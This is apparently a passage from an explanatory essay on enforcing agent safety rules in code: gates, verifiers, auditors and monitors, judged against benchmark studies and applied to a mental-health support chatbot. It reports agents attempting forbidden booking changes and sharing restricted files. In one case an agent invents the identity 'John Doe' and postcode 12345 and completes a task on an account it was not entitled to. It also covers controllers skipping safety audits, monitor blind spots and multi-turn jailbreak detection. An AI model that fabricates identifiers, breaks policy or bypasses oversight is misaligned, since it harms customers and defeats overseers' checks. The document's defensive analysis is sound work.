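GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%. The 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points, and nobody has repeated the test. GPT-5.2 still attempted some forbidden changes, and a gate stopped at least one action in 43 of its 250 runs. Both models are now well behind the best available, and a current model would probably attempt fewer forbidden changes and gain less from the gates.

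The gates helped only because the booking tools accepted forbidden changes. In a retail version of the benchmark, the tools already enforced most of the rules, and a similar set of gates lowered success slightly, from 62.5% to 57.8%, though the difference could be due to chance. Part of the drop came from a bug that blocked corrected requests. If a developer controls the tool, building the rule into it is simpler than adding a gate.

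### How often the gates were right

To check the gates, Reddy and colleagues compared each block with the benchmark's correct solution. They counted a block as wrong if the correct solution included the change the gate had stopped.

| Gate | Blocks | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Reading a record before changing it | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 (5%) |
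| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

The cancellation gate produced almost all of the improvement and was the only gate whose removal lowered the success rate. Code applies a badly written rule as reliably as a good one, and the baggage gate was wrong in 40 of 42 cases, which at a real airline would mean refusing legitimate customer requests.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from blocking alone, because the gate also returns its reason for rejecting an action, which may help the agent find a better one. Reddy and colleagues didn't test a more forceful prompt, and they evaluated the gates on the same tasks they used while writing them. The gates also failed open, which avoids spoiling a benchmark run with a false block but would be a poor choice for a safety check.

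### The argument for putting required steps in a program

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a general argument for this approach in *LLM-as-Code*. They distinguish between steps that need judgement, such as summarising a text, and steps that only have to happen in the right order. Suppose an agent has to fetch eight web pages, summarise each one and write a report. If a model decides what to do next after every page, it may fetch the first page twice, miss the fifth or stop early, whereas a three-line loop fetches every page once.

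A clear instruction makes the right step more likely but can't guarantee it, because the model chooses each step by sampling from a range of likely continuations. Stronger models make fewer errors per step, but over a long task even rare errors accumulate. Qi and colleagues conclude that a program should control the order of the steps and call the model only where a task needs judgement.

If a controller calls the safety auditor on 99% of turns and its lapses are independent, it will skip at least one audit in about 39% of 50-turn conversations. At 99.9%, the figure is about 5%. A program that calls the auditor on every turn skips an audit only if it has a bug or the service fails.

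The conclusion is right, but sampling is only part of the problem. Barbieri and colleagues ran both models at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness, and 87% of Claude's plans still broke the approval rules. A model with no randomness could make the same mistake every time. The better reason to use code is that it enforces the rules whether the model's errors are random or consistent.

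The guarantee is also limited, because in the design that Qi and colleagues propose, a program can let the model choose the next stage. If the program calls the auditor only after certain choices, the audit still depends on the model. The customer service result in favour of a single model therefore doesn't contradict the argument, because the controller that performed worse there also relied on a model to choose the branches.

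Qi and colleagues offer some evidence from a system that operates a computer on a user's behalf. It completed 86.8% of tasks in three areas of the OSWorld benchmark within 15 steps. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 72.1% in an ordinary setup with up to 100 steps. The two systems probably differed in more than what controlled the loop, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the change of controller. Qi and colleagues also accept that a model may be the better controller for open-ended work such as brainstorming. A supportive conversation is fairly open-ended too, but the rule that someone must check each reply is fixed.

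### Finding a safe alternative after a block

The Verifier Tax study shows that a safety check can be guaranteed to run and still achieve little. Sah and colleagues tested a verifier that is a prompted model, but code calls it before every action, so the agent can't skip it. With a verifier, agents completed between 0% and 5.3% of tasks both correctly and safely, depending on the model, the type of verifier and the kind of task. Without one, they completed between 0% and 2.6%. The verifier also roughly doubled or tripled the amount of text the models had to process.

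The software accepts an action after three rejections, but this happened in only 28 of 1,980 runs and was not the main cause. The agents more often failed to find an acceptable alternative, and the verifier seems to have missed an important kind of violation.

In one retail run without a verifier, a customer didn't want to share his personal details. The agent made up the name John Doe and the postal code 12345, looked them up, and completed the task on the account the system returned. Sah and colleagues found made-up or unsupported identifiers in 93.7% of the retail runs by the larger of their two models. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the verifier stopped 94% of that model's rule-breaking actions in retail. Stopping 94% of the made-up identifiers would have taken roughly 10,000 rejections, but the verifiers intervened only about 2,400 times in the whole study. The 94%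 probably covers mainly the violations that the verifier's prompt led it to look for.

Ordinary code might catch invented identifiers better than a model, which can easily overlook a made-up customer number when reading a transcript. Sah and colleagues propose a gate that compares each identifier with those in earlier tool results and rejects any that don't match, though they haven't tested it.

Blocking achieved little in this study but clearly raised success in the airline experiment, perhaps because of what remains to be done after a block. If a customer isn't entitled to a cancellation, blocking it leaves the database in the correct state and the agent only has to explain. When the agent skips the identity check for a customer who is entitled to a change, it must still do the check and make the change after being blocked. In one successful run, the verifier rejected a flight change for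 this reason, and the agent apologised, asked for identification and finished the job. Most agents didn't recover so well. Reddy and colleagues also describe a task in which the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five times.

This problem is harder for a dialogue system, which must replace a blocked reply with a suitable one. Dantas and colleagues mention two other benchmarks with a similar gap between avoiding unsafe actions and finishing tasks safely. On one, an agent designed for safety narrowed the gap substantially.

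### When the necessary facts are missing

Code also can't apply a rule to facts it doesn't have. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, studied this problem with a benchmark called PhantomPolicy. In one case, a user asks an office assistant to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder holds three files with ordinary names. One, the "Team Reference Sheet", is meant only for managers and human resources, but nothing the assistant can see indicates this, so it shares all three.

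Wu and Gong gave five models 60 risky requests like this one and 60 harmless ones. Without any policy in the prompt, the models broke the rules in 95.3% of the risky runs. The prompt included instructions to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which probably raised that figure. When Wu and Gong added the general rules but still withheld facts such as which files were restricted, the rate fell to 40.7%.

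This is a large improvement from a few lines of text, and it counts against the idea that rules in a prompt are useless. But the models couldn't have worked out which file was restricted, so they must have relied on general caution or on hints in the request. The effect also varied greatly between models, with violation rates from 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for GPT-5.4 nano. The written policy in PhantomPolicy cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's violations from 90% to 25%, but the same model's violations rose sharply when Barbieri and colleagues gave it a written policy. Whether policy text helps evidently depends on the task and the wording as well as the model, so a good result in one system doesn't reliably predict the result in another.

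Wu and Gong then built a code checker with access to the hidden facts. It correctly classified 93% of the runs that had no policy in the prompt and raised only five false alarms. It failed to block 37 of the 304 violations, although in ten of those cases it would have paused to ask the user. A simpler filter, which searched only the visible text for signs such as salary terms and sums of money, caught 40% of the violations. Both were ordinary code, so most of the difference must have come from the information each could use.

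The checker's advantage depends on complete records. In another test, the checker caught every violation when Wu and Gong gave it a complete database. It caught 87% on average after they deleted a random 10% of the people, files and other entries, and 52% after they deleted half.

A mental health service could have the same problem. Suppose a hospital has just discharged a patient after a suicide attempt, and the record is in a system that the chatbot can't read. Neither a prompt nor a gate can take the record into account, and neither can an auditor that never receives it, even if it is called on every turn. The checker also examined only the agent's actions, such as sending a file, and not the text of its replies. In a support chat, most of the harm would come from that text.

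### Writing emotional harm as a rule

Gates work best when the records and the proposed action are enough to decide the case. Reddy and colleagues note that gates alone are not enough for rules that require human judgement. A rule against cancelling a ticket after the flight is easy to write as code, but a rule against making a grieving person feel dismissed isn't, because the same sentence can comfort one person and hurt another.

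Some rules about dialogue can nevertheless be written precisely. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for conversations in which a user tries to get harmful instructions out of a chatbot over several turns. Its software first records which of 15 observable facts are true of each turn, such as that the user has asked the chatbot to continue or that the reply contains detailed steps. Ten rules then forbid certain combinations of these facts. Four of the rules apply within a single turn and six apply across two consecutive turns.

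One of these rules is violated when a user states a harmful aim in one turn and asks the chatbot to continue in the next, and the chatbot then gives detailed help without refusing. The program stores the fact that the user stated a harmful aim after the first turn, and reports a violation if the next turn completes the pattern. It can hold back the chatbot's reply until this check is finished. It also records the words that led to each fact, so someone can later see what caused the alarm.

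A developer could try to write a rule for a support chat in the same way. Let S mean that the user's message contains a sign of suicidal thoughts, Q that the reply asks about them, and H that the reply explains how to get help. A simple rule would forbid any conversation in which

F(S ∧ ¬Q ∧ ¬H)

is true. F means "at some turn", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The rule is broken if the user shows a sign of suicidal thoughts and the reply neither asks about them nor offers help.

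This rule would catch a cheerful reply that ignores the warning. But it would accept "Are you suicidal? You have so much to be grateful for", because that reply contains the question, and it would flag a novelist who wants help with a scene about a suicidal character. Li and colleagues describe the same difficulty in their own field, where broad rules penalise harmless conversations about sensitive subjects and narrow rules miss attacks made up of innocent-looking messages.

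Rules in code also depend on correct facts. Li and colleagues prove that their monitor applies its rules correctly to the facts it is given, but the proof doesn't cover mistakes in extracting those facts from the text. Their software extracts them with fixed text patterns, which would have trouble recognising that a man who has given away his dog may be at risk. A model could do this better, but its answers could vary from one run to the next, as happened with the clinicians' rules described earlier.

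Models aren't yet reliable at writing the rules, either. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which models translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Nearly all the translations were valid in form, but GPT-4o captured the intended meaning only 24.8% of the time, and the best specially trained model did so 34.2% of the time. Newer models would probably do much better. A rule can still run without errors and have the wrong meaning, so clinicians should check a rule about emotional harm against real examples before anyone relies on it.

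### Code calls the auditor and a model judges the reply

The sensible division is to let code guarantee that the audit happens and let a model judge the content. Qi and colleagues make room for this, since their programs leave judgements such as whether a check has passed to the model. In a support chat, one turn could work like this:

1. The user's message arrives. Code stores it and collects the earlier conversation and any safety notes.
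2. A model chooses the role agents, which draft a reply.
3. Code holds the draft back and sends it to the auditor together with the material from step 1.
4. The auditor, also a model, returns one of three fixed values: approve, revise or block.
5. Code sends the draft only if the value is "approve". It treats a timeout, an error or any other answer as a block.
6. After "revise", a role agent gets one more attempt, and code sends the new draft to the auditor too.
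7. After a block or a second "revise", code sends a fixed message that clinicians have written and alerts a member of staff.

A custom selection function in AutoGen could enforce the call in step 3, but the application would still have to hold back the draft. Developers who prefer a single model to a team of agents can keep the same arrangement and have that model write the draft in step 2.

Code can also take over questions that have a factual answer, such as whether every crisis number in the reply is on an approved list, or whether the user has agreed before the chatbot contacts a relative. Like the approval rules in the security experiment, these only require a program to look something up. The auditor still has to judge whether the reply sounds cold, or whether a question about medication hides a plan to overdose.

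This design raises the invocation rate to 100%, apart from bugs, and prevents unapproved drafts from reaching the user. It doesn't improve the auditor's detection rate. It also doesn't ensure that the second draft is better than the first, which is why the fixed message in step 7 matters. That message may be impersonal, but its contents are known in advance and don't depend on whether a model recovers from a rejection.

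The auditor also follows a prompt, so the problems with written rules remain. Claude's response to the security policy suggests that a longer list of rules may not make an auditor stricter. A developer should measure the auditor's detection rate and false alarm rate again after every change to its prompt or model. The coded checks need similar attention, because a gate as inaccurate as the one for baggage could block good replies for months unnoticed. Reading a sample of blocked drafts each week would reveal such errors.

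The guarantee is much easier to test. The software can log every approval and every message it sends, and the developer can search for messages without a matching approval. Any such message points to a bug that an engineer can reproduce and fix, whereas a controller that skipped the auditor once might not skip it the next time.
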